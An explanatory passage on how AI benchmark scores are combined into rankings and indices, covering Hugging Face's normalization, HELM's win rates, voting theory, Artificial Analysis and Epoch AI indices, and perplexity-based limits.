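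The rule also assumes that models guess when they don't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that the leaderboard's tests generally give no credit for "I don't know". On a four-choice test, a model that answered 20% of the questions correctly and "I don't know" to the rest would get a normalized score of zero. If it guessed on the rest, it could expect 40% correct and a normalized score of 20.

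As with the human scores, the reference levels set the weights, which are the last column of the table. They can reverse the order of two models:

| | Four-choice accuracy | Ten-choice accuracy | Raw average | Normalized average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 60% | 50% | 55.0 | (46.7 + 44.4) / 2 = 45.6 |
| Model D | 50% | 61% | 55.5 | (33.3 + 56.7) / 2 = 45.0 |

The weight that rescaling gives a test depends on the number of answer options, not on how well models do, so a four-choice test would get the same weight if every model scored 90%. In InfoQ's *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison* (2024), the maintainer Alina Lozovskaia said that the method gives more weight to tests on which models perform close to random, which is not quite right.

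A perfect mark is a less arbitrary upper level than one person's score at a video game, and no model can exceed it, so no single test can dominate the average as Zaxxon did. The lower level, however, was set too low for MMLU-Pro. In the discussion *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, the user ekurtic pointed out that about 17% of the test's questions have only three to nine options. The true chance level must therefore lie between 10.2% and 14.0%, and an accuracy of 60% should be rescaled to between 53.5 and 55.5 instead of 55.6. The maintainers agreed and hoped to correct the calculation, but later closed the discussion for inactivity.

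### What moved the ranking

Rescaling changed which tests looked hardest. Models averaged lowest on MATH and MMLU-Pro in raw scores, but on MATH and GPQA after normalization, because most models barely beat guessing on GPQA.

To show how models could change places, Hugging Face described two models with a written test and a two-choice test. One scores 0 and 52, the other 10 and 40, so the raw averages are 26 and 25. By the official rule, 52 becomes 4 and 40 becomes 0. The averages are then 2 and 5, and the model that got some written answers right moves ahead. (The launch post gives slightly different figures, but the order is the same.)

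Half of the old top ten, including Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, stayed in fairly stable positions in the new ranking. The tests and the formula changed together, so we can't tell how much the formula contributed to the other models' changes in rank.

On GPQA, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a published normalized score of 4.92, against 19.67 for the version without instruction training. The corresponding accuracies are about 28.7% and 39.8%. Rescaling stretched a gap of 11 points to nearly 15, which adds about 0.6 points to the difference between the two models' six-test averages. Qwen2 led the instruction-trained Llama by more than 6 points overall, so an effect of this size would not have erased its lead.

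Weights also matter less when the same models do well on every test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study of 591 models from the leaderboard's first version, in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73. But among thousands of models, many have nearly equal averages, and small changes can move them many places in the ranking.

*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that Hugging Face re-marked the MATH answers of all 3,751 submitted models because the old program required a fixed phrase before the answer and rejected many correct answers in other forms. The average model gained 4.66 points on MATH, which raised its six-test average by about 0.8 points. The MATH scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled, and many models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking, although the top four stayed the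 same. Changing the reference levels or the averaging method could not have corrected this error, because the answers were marked before either step.

### Retirement in March 2025

The corrected ranking lasted a month. The leaderboard stopped accepting models on 13 March 2025, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Its creators considered the six tests obsolete now that models could reason at length and act as agents. The next day burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended others. One reader replied that developers had lost the place to compare their models with everyone else's.

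*La Leaderboard* (2025), which covers Spanish and other languages of Spain and Latin America, uses the same formula to rescale its results between chance and the maximum.

Hugging Face now lists the Open LLM Leaderboard as an archived project with more than 11,000 evaluated models. The archive contains two scales. When Abulaphia asked about the older results in *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?*, a maintainer confirmed that they were all raw scores.

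## HELM: ranking language models by the share of rivals they beat

Hugging Face rescaled each test to a common scale. HELM, Stanford University's suite for language models, at first counted only how often each model scored higher than its rivals, so it needed no common scale.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched HELM in November 2022. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the suite had 16 core tests and seven categories of measurement, and covered 98 of the 112 possible combinations. The categories included accuracy, toxicity and efficiency, which have no common unit.

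HELM measured even accuracy in several ways. For multiple-choice questions, it counted exact matches. For short written answers, it often used F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. A smaller 2023 version, HELM Lite, added translation and scored it with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation. A BLEU score of 0.3 and an accuracy of 30% look alike but measure different things. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) considered a simple average of such numbers easy to understand but "dubious semantically".

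The problem is worse when the ranges differ too. *VHELM* (2024), HELM's version for models that also interpret images, combines exact-match scores, which can't exceed 1, with a judge model's ratings of around 3. In a simple average, 0.3 rating points would count as much as 30 percentage points of exact-match accuracy.

HELM's solution was the mean win rate. With n models, the formula is

mean win rate of A = average over the tests of [number of other models A beats / (n − 1)]

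A model that beats half of its rivals on one test and all of them on another has a mean win rate of 0.75, whatever units the tests use. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that the win rate depends on the full set of models compared and means nothing by itself.

### Two newcomers reverse the order

Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tests. With only these two models, A leads by 2/3 to 1/3. The sponsor then adds models C and D:

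| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean score | Mean win rate, A and B only | Mean win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70.0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 75 | 64 | 68 | 69.0 | 1/3 | 7/9 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 65 | 51.7 | | 1/3 |
| D | 45 | 42 | 62 | 49.7 | | 2/9 |

A beats all three rivals on the first two tests and none on the third, so its mean win rate is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3. B's is (2/3 + 2/3 + 1) / 3 = 7/9. B now leads, although neither model's scores have changed.

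This is because a win rate measures how many places apart two models rank. A ranks one place ahead of B on each of the first two tests. On the third, B was one place ahead of A until C and D were added between them, which put B three places ahead. The other models therefore determine how much each test counts, much as the human player's scores do for Atari games.

The mean win rate also can't show progress over time. Without ties, every comparison on a test produces one win and one loss, so the average win rate across models is always 1/2. If every model improved by 20 points on every test, the win rates would stay the same.

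In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) analysed HELM's results for 37 models and found that removing a low-ranked model could change which one came first, because each model's score depends on the rivals included.

### What Arrow's theorem implies

The mean win rate is closely related to the Borda count, an 18th-century voting method. Each voter ranks the n candidates, who get n − 1 points for first place, n − 2 for second and so on down to zero. If the tests are the voters and the models are the candidates, A gets 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 points and B gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. Dividing by the maximum of 9 gives their mean win rates.

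In social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual rankings into a collective one, the property that fails here is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires the overall order of A and B to depend only on how each voter orders those two. The formal definition keeps the set of candidates fixed, but the mean win rate fails even then. If C and D came last on all three tests, A would lead B by 8/9 to 7/9. Moving C and D between B and A on the third test puts B ahead, although every test still orders A and B the same way.

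The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this failure is hard to avoid. As *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) states the theorem, no deterministic voting system for three or more candidates can have all of these properties:

- independence of irrelevant alternatives
- Pareto efficiency, which means that if every voter prefers A to B, so does the overall ranking
- no dictator, a single voter who always decides the result

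A sponsor who uses only the tests' rankings therefore has to give up at least one of these properties or accept a rule that sometimes produces no consistent ranking. But the theorem doesn't prove that every overall score is flawed in this way. *Absolute Ranking* (2024), which is about comparing optimization algorithms, points out that benchmarks have raw measurements, so sponsors don't have to use ranks. The arithmetic mean of the scores keeps A at 70 and B at 69 whichever rivals enter. In exchange, the sponsor has to decide how many points on one test are worth a point on another. (The scales must also not depend on the entrants. Setting the best model on each test to 1 and the worst to 0 would bring the problem back.)

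The theorem also covers every conceivable set of rankings, but real results may not include the ones that cause problems. Majority rule, for example, places A above B if A wins on more tests, regardless of other models, but it can produce cycles. If three tests rank three models X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two tests to one. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) discusses a condition, due to the economist Amartya Sen, that rules out such cycles. Among any three models, at least one must never rank first, never rank second or never rank last across the tests.

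### One answer in a thousand

A win rate also ignores the size of a win. Suppose one model beats another by 0.1 points on two tests and loses by 30 points on a third. It has the higher win rate, 2/3 to 1/3, although its mean score is about 10 points lower. If each test has 1,000 questions, 0.1 points is one answer, so one more correct answer from the second model on each of the first two tests would turn both of the first model's wins into ties.

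Small gaps are common among leading models. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) examined 15 strong models from 2025, using HELM results and a coding benchmark. Its statistical method could not certify either of the two highest-scoring models as better than the other on any test. A win rate still counts a full win for the model with the higher score.

### The change to mean scores

HELM dropped the mean win rate in stages. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) averaged scores between 0 and 1 from five safety tests. The main ranking switched to mean scores in March 2025 with a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, which compared 22 models on five tests. Stanford CRFM (2025) made the switch because the mean win rate depends on which models are compared, and small changes in test scores can reverse the ranks it produces.

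The new tests were also easier to average. Four of them already had scores between 0 and 1. The fifth, WildBench, tests conversation, and three judge models rate each answer from 1 to 10. HELM rescales the average rating as follows:

rescaled score = (rating − 1) / 9

A rating of 7 becomes 0.67. One rating point adds 0.11 to the score, as much as 111 more correct answers out of 1,000 on a knowledge test. This equivalence comes from the endpoints of the rating scale, and nobody has shown that the two improvements are equally valuable.

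Unlike the Open LLM Leaderboard, HELM doesn't subtract the effect of guessing, so the two suites report scores for the same test on different scales. They also ranked two models differently on MMLU-Pro. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.639 and Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.553 on HELM, while Qwen led by 0.514 to 0.479 on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Rescaling can't reverse the order of two models on a single test, so the difference must come from how each sponsor ran it. The prompts, the sample of questions and the program that extracts the answers can all differ, and HELM used compressed versions of both models.

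HELM's later leaderboards for long documents and Arabic also use mean scores. The project went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

### The same results under both rules

The long-document leaderboard of September 2025 shows how much the choice of rule can matter, because Stanford CRFM published the score of every model on every test. These are the top five of its 11 models. The last column applies the old rule to all 11, counting a tie as half a win:

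| | Simple questions | Multi-step questions | Questions about a novel | Summary of a novel | Finding a repeated request | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.588 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.530 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.151 | 0.216 | 0.527 | 0.70 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.146 | 0.256 | 0.525 | 0.67 |
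| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.519 | 0.72 |

GPT-4.1 leads under both rules, but GPT-4.1 mini drops from second place to fifth, and Maverick rises from fifth to second. Maverick beats mini on three of the five tests, but two of those wins are by 0.1 and 0.7 points, while mini's two wins are by 4 and 9 points.

Mini and Palmyra follow the same pattern as the invented example. Mini beats Palmyra on three of the five tests, so it would lead by 0.6 to 0.4 if they were the only models. With all 11 models compared, Palmyra leads by 0.67 to 0.65.

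The mean score also has a weakness here. Summaries are scored by word overlap with a reference summary, and all 11 models score between 0.110 and 0.176. The difference between the best and worst summarizer changes the mean by only 1.3 points, whereas the simple questions can change it by 6.4. Summarizing therefore has very little influence on a ranking by mean score, only because the overlap formula gives the models similar scores. HELM chose win rates because of this problem.

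### Five voting rules on GLUE and SuperGLUE

Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, applied several voting rules to published results from two suites of language tests, GLUE with 30 systems and SuperGLUE with 22. They checked whether each rule had the same leader as the arithmetic mean. They also started with two random systems, added the others one at a time and counted how often a newcomer changed the existing order. The last two columns give the averages over 50 repetitions:

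| Rule | How it works | Leader on GLUE | Leader on SuperGLUE | Order changes, GLUE | Order changes, SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | n − 1 points for first place, down to 0 | Same | Same | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Dowdall | 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on | Same | Different | 9.1 | 4.2 |
| Plurality | 1 point for first place only | Same | Different | 5.3 | 2.0 |
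| Copeland | Rivals beaten by majority, minus rivals lost to | Same | Different | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Minimax | Ranks systems by their worst majority defeat | Same | Same | 2.9 | 1.1 |

The leader changed in three of the ten cases, all on SuperGLUE. Lower places changed more, and on GLUE the human baseline rose by up to 13 places. Newly added systems never changed the order under the arithmetic mean, but they did so several times under the Borda count, the rule most similar to HELM's old one. Plurality's figures are lower partly because it left 25 of the 30 GLUE systems tied with another.

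Rankings based on people's votes can also depend on which models are entered. On such leaderboards, people choose the better of two models' answers, and the sponsor calculates ratings from the results, as in chess. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that including one family of models could move others by up to four places. Part of this effect came from the extra votes, since removing the same number of votes at random also moved models. It also found that adding ten copies of a carefully chosen rival moved one model from 19th place to 4th.

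### The case for ranks

Ranks still have advantages. They don't require a common unit, so a sponsor can combine accuracy with running time without deciding how many seconds a correct answer is worth. A single extreme result can't dominate the way one game dominated the early Atari averages. Rescaling a test has no effect as long as it preserves the order of the models, so nobody has to argue about where to set the zero or the upper level.

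Ranks may also make cheating harder. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, asked how many tests a developer would have to include in a model's training data to bring it to first place. They calculated this for each of 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a general knowledge test, using HELM's results, and for each of 4,507 models on 24 reasoning tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The table gives the median number of tests:

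| | MMLU, 57 subjects | Reasoning, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority rule | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

A perfect score on a few subjects where every other model does badly raises a model's mean score a lot, but it adds no more to the model's win rate than narrowly coming first would. To get a high win rate, a model has to beat strong rivals on most of the tests.

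Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a test always produces a perfect score and never harms the model elsewhere, which exaggerates what cheating can achieve under any rule. The medians also describe typical models, but models already near the top have the most to gain. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could reach first place by training on at most five subjects under the arithmetic mean, compared with one under the mean win rate. This difference is in the same direction but is too small to prove much. In both sets of results, one model beat every other by majority, so majority rule would have produced a clear winner regardless of which other models took part.

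## Indices of general AI capability: Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and perplexity

Language models improve so quickly that a test can stop being useful within a year or two. Hugging Face replaced every test on its leaderboard in 2024, then closed the leaderboard in 2025 because the new tests were obsolete too. Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI still publish a single number for a model's general capability, but they handle old tests differently. Artificial Analysis, a private tester, replaces them and issues a new version of its index. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps the old results and uses a statistical model to put old and new tests on one scale. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity, which doesn't use tasks, as another common measure.

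### Nine tests in four categories

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the tests in version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, the current one since November 2026:

| Category | Test | Content | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks from long business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 657 office workflows | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | 100 tasks based on long documents | 5% |
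| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 command-line tasks | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 command-line tasks | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 | 40 physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 knowledge questions | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

The index is the weighted arithmetic mean of the results. Each category has a weight of 25%, but the weight of a single question depends on the benchmark. Although CritPt and HLE-Diamond each have a weight of 10%, one CritPt physics problem is worth 0.25 index points, as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions at 0.01 points each.

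Most of the results are percentages, but AA-Briefcase produces Elo ratings, which come from chess. Judges compare the models' work in pairs, and the ratings also take into account how many fixed criteria each model meets. Artificial Analysis sets the rating of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at medium reasoning effort, to 1000 and converts all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1:

result = (Elo − 500) / 2000

GPT-5.5 therefore gets 0.25, or 25%. A model rated 100 points higher gets 30%, which adds 0.75 points to its index. Ratings below 500 count as 0 and those above 2500 as 1. These two limits work like the random and human levels for Atari games, and Artificial Analysis may move them as models improve.

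An Elo rating also depends on which other models are compared, as HELM's win rates did. To keep new models from changing older scores, Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses in the index when it adds a model. The published rating can still change. Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, warns that the official total may then differ from the average of the current category scores.

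He gives Mistral Large 4 scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions, with an overall score of 26.0. The knowledge work score is about three times the science score, but the science tests may be harder, so the ratio doesn't show that the model is three times as good at knowledge work as at science.

### Nine versions in 2026

Artificial Analysis used nine versions of the index between January and November 2026. None of the ten tests in January's version 4.0 is still in the index unchanged. Some, such as Terminal-Bench, were replaced by newer editions, and others, such as GPQA, were dropped.

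These changes can alter the score of a model that has not changed itself. On 31 May 2026, GPT-5.5 at medium effort scored 57 on version 4.0, according to lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a copy of the ranking. In September, version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase with a weight of 15%. Under the current conversion, GPT-5.5 gets 25% on that test. If its average on all the others had stayed at 57, its new index would be

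0.85 × 57 + 0.15 × 25 = 52.2

This one addition would cost the model almost five points. (Its official score also reflects other changes to the tests and weights.)

Even a change of grader can affect the scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1 with newer AI models as graders and a newer edition of one test. Scores rose slightly, while the rankings stayed largely the same. Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 63. Claude Opus 4.8 had led the May ranking with 61, but the two-point difference doesn't measure Anthropic's progress, because the tests, weights and graders had all changed.

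As with SPEC CPU, no single factor converts scores from one version to another. Comparisons within a version are much safer. For version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis regraded all models on the revised physics test.

### How Epoch AI links different tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) for comparing models that were never run on the same benchmarks. The method borrows from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions.

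The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. A curve then predicts the model's score on the benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. More capable models score higher, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

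Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 mini at medium effort scored 78% on a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath, a collection of much harder problems. Many such pairs of scores show how much harder FrontierMath is.

An invented example shows how this can link two benchmarks even if no model has taken both. All slopes are 1, and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0:

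| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 88% | 27% | not tested | 2 |
| Model Q | not tested | 73% | 12% | 4 |
| Difficulty | 0 | 3 | 6 | |

1. On the curve, 88% corresponds to a capability 2 units above the difficulty, so P's capability is 2.
2. P's 27% on the medium benchmark is what a model 1 unit below the difficulty would get, so that difficulty is 3.
3. Q's 73% puts it 1 unit above the medium benchmark, at 4.
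4. Q's 12% puts the hard benchmark 2 units above Q, at 6.

The hard benchmark is therefore 6 units above the easy one. The method also predicts the two missing results. P should score about 2% on the hard benchmark, and Q about 98% on the easy one. But with only two models, a single odd result would shift everything after it in the chain. A real analysis also has to estimate the slopes, so it needs many overlapping results.

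### Anchors in place of a reference machine

The test results can't determine the zero or the unit of this scale. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change any difference C − D. Multiplying all capabilities and difficulties by 10 and dividing the slopes by 10 also leaves every prediction unchanged. Someone has to fix two points by convention, using models or benchmarks called anchors.

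Epoch AI fixed its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its tables list GPT-5 at high effort at 150.00, with no margin of error. If P and Q were the anchors, multiplying all capabilities by 10 and adding 110 would put P at 130 and Q at 150. The same conversion would give the three benchmarks difficulties of 110, 140 and 170.

Q's capability is twice P's on the first scale and 15% higher on the second, although both scales give the same predicted results. ECI scores can therefore be compared by difference but not by ratio. The unit is also arbitrary. Epoch AI estimated that the leading models improved by about 0.6 units a year on the paper's original scale. On the ECI, Epoch AI measures an improvement of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The two figures cover different periods, but most of the difference between them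 comes from the unit.

Different anchors would rescale all the scores without changing the order of the models, much as a different reference machine does for SPEC. But new test results for an anchor can change the other models' scores. If Epoch AI raised its estimate of GPT-5's capability after further tests, GPT-5 would stay at 150 and the other models above 130 would lose points.

### How precise is one number?

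Epoch AI publishes a confidence interval with most scores. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. That interval is 6.8 points wide, or about six months of progress at 14 points a year.

One cause of such uncertainty is a shortage of hard benchmarks, which the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists as a limitation of the method. The curve is nearly flat at the top, so a score there gives little information about a model's capability. With a slope of 0.1, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to a gain of 0.4 capability points, but going from 98% to 99% corresponds to a gain of 7. If a leading model had been tested only on easy benchmarks, a few badly worded questions could greatly change its estimated capability. According to the same page, the index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks.

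The method also assumes that a single capability describes each model. All the curves rise with capability, so a model with a higher ECI should do better on every benchmark, apart from random variation. Real models don't always fit this pattern. For example, GPT-4.1 mini and Palmyra X5 each beat the other on some of HELM's long-document tests. However, results on the first Open LLM Leaderboard's tests were strongly correlated, so one number can capture much of what they measured. A single number works best for general-purpose models and poorly for a model built mainly for one kind of task.

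*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that ECI points are equal steps only under the assumed curve. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. One could stretch the upper part of the capability scale, adjust the curve to match, and predict the same test scores. The models would stay in the same order, but steady progress of 14 points a year would become accelerating progress.

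### GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on both indices

When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 in January 2026, GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 51, as *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports. Epoch AI's figures put Gemini 3 Pro first:

| | Epoch Capabilities Index | Intelligence Index v4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | no higher than 51 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | 51 (highest) |

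GPT-5.2's ECI lies within the interval for Gemini 3 Pro, so the two-point gap may be due to chance. The indices also use different tests and combine them differently. Artificial Analysis sets each test's weight in advance, while in the ECI a result's influence depends on the fitted curves and on which benchmarks the model was run on.

The numbers 51 and 152 obviously belong to different scales, but differences on the two indices have no fixed exchange rate either. To see why, suppose that one sponsor averages the easy and medium benchmarks from the example, and another averages the medium and hard ones. On the scale with P at 130 and Q at 150, models would get these scores:

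| Capability | Easy and medium | Medium and hard |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 57.5 | 14.3 |
| 140 | 72.6 | 27.4 |
| 150 | 85.7 | 42.5 |
| 160 | 93.7 | 57.5 |
| 170 | 97.5 | 72.6 |

Raising a model's capability from 130 to 140 adds 15 points to the easier average, but raising it from 160 to 170 adds only 4. On the harder average, the same increases add 13 and 15 points. If the first sponsor replaced its easy benchmark with the hard one, a model with a capability of 150 would score 42.5 instead of 85.7.

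Real models add another complication, because two with the same ECI can have different strengths and so get different averages. Even so, some people combine the two indices. *LLM Benchmark Results* describes a private ranking that includes both, along with two other scores, and gives the ECI this weight:

weight = 30% × (1 − width of the model's confidence interval / range of ECI scores)

If the models' scores span 20 points, a model with an interval of 3 points gets an ECI weight of 25.5%, and one with an interval of 7 points gets 19.5%. This reduces the influence of uncertain scores, but the ranking then uses a slightly different formula for each model.

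### Perplexity as a common measure

Both indices depend on tests that become less useful over time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues for a measure that developers could share and use as a basis for common safety standards. The measure applies to pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text.

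Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate perplexity using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester looks up the probability the model gave to each correct next token, takes the negative natural logarithms and averages them. This average is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss, and the perplexity is e raised to that power.

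Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 0.25, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.4. The negative logarithms are 1.39, 0.69 and 0.92, which average 1.00, so the perplexity is e^1.00, or about 2.7. This equals the geometric mean of the reciprocals of the probabilities, 4, 2 and 2.5. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

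overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of Pachocki's figures. The last column converts them, assuming natural logarithms per token:

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

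The models' abilities differ enormously despite the small differences in value. The formula doesn't connect a value such as 0.76 with a particular skill, so anyone setting a limit has to learn from earlier models what tends to happen near that limit.

### Why tokenizer and text must match

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, and different model families use different ones. Here two models predict the example sentence equally well, but the second tokenizer splits "chocolate" in two:

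| | First tokenizer | Second tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to predict | really, like, chocolate | really, like, choc, olate |
| Probabilities | 0.25, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.4, 1 |
| Probability of the whole text | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Log-perplexity per character | 0.136 | 0.136 |

After "choc", the second model assigns "olate" a probability of 1. This extra token lowers the average by 0.25, which is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and the model that produced the mathematics results. Tokenizers differ less than this over a long text, but the error can still matter when the real differences are a few hundredths. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this error.

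This problem may affect OpenAI's own series. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that the published graph doesn't correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer tokens for the same text. Without a correction, GPT-4o would therefore look worse than it should next to GPT-4.

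A model's score also depends on the text, because some texts are easier to predict than others. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of material from its own codebase that they had not seen in training. Anthropic has since published its own curve. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, not their heights, because each company uses its own data and units.

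Some comparisons still hold after a change of unit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. If OpenAI had divided by the number of characters throughout, both rates would be smaller, but the second would still be about seven times the first.

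A different text could change even this ratio. One objection to OpenAI's graph is that newer models train on more code, so they may have improved more at predicting code than other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the perplexity of 19 models on three mixtures of datasets (code, web pages and miscellaneous texts) and found that the results were strongly correlated. This suggests the choice of text matters little for broad mixtures, although the correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker. The models he tested were open-weight, so the result may not hold for OpenAI's.

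Ivanov's method also shows what a common measurement could look like. He used only texts newer than the models' training data and made the results independent of the tokenizer. To measure OpenAI's and Anthropic's models this way, someone would need access to their unreleased base models, or the companies would have to run an agreed test themselves.

Even models with identical perplexity on the same text may differ in their ability on tasks. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on others and on practical tasks. They found that the relationship depended mainly on the training data and tokenizer, and much less on model size. Two companies with different training data could therefore reach the same perplexity limit with models of different ability.

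### Kaplan's objections to a perplexity limit

OpenAI wants to use the measure to slow development down when necessary. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each limit only after reaching a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

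Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the second stage of training, and it doesn't affect the result because testers measure loss on the model as it was before that stage.

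Kaplan's evidence includes scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives for four OpenAI models:

| | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

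(The index in the table is not Epoch AI's. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted the public method and added many internal benchmarks, and too few results link these to the public ones for direct comparisons. Epoch AI's own score for o3 is 147.06.)

The recent acceleration of AI appears at different times in the two kinds of measure. The best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, while OpenAI's log-perplexity did not start falling faster until February 2026. The earlier change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning, which would explain why it didn't show up in pretraining loss.

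Ivanov estimated how much a limit on perplexity could slow AI progress. He predicted each model's ECI from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the leading open models overall. If this also held for the most advanced companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress (95% interval: 35% to 75% of the current speed). Ivanov doubts that the figure would apply exactly to those companies, especially since a limit would force them to rely on other ways of improving their models.

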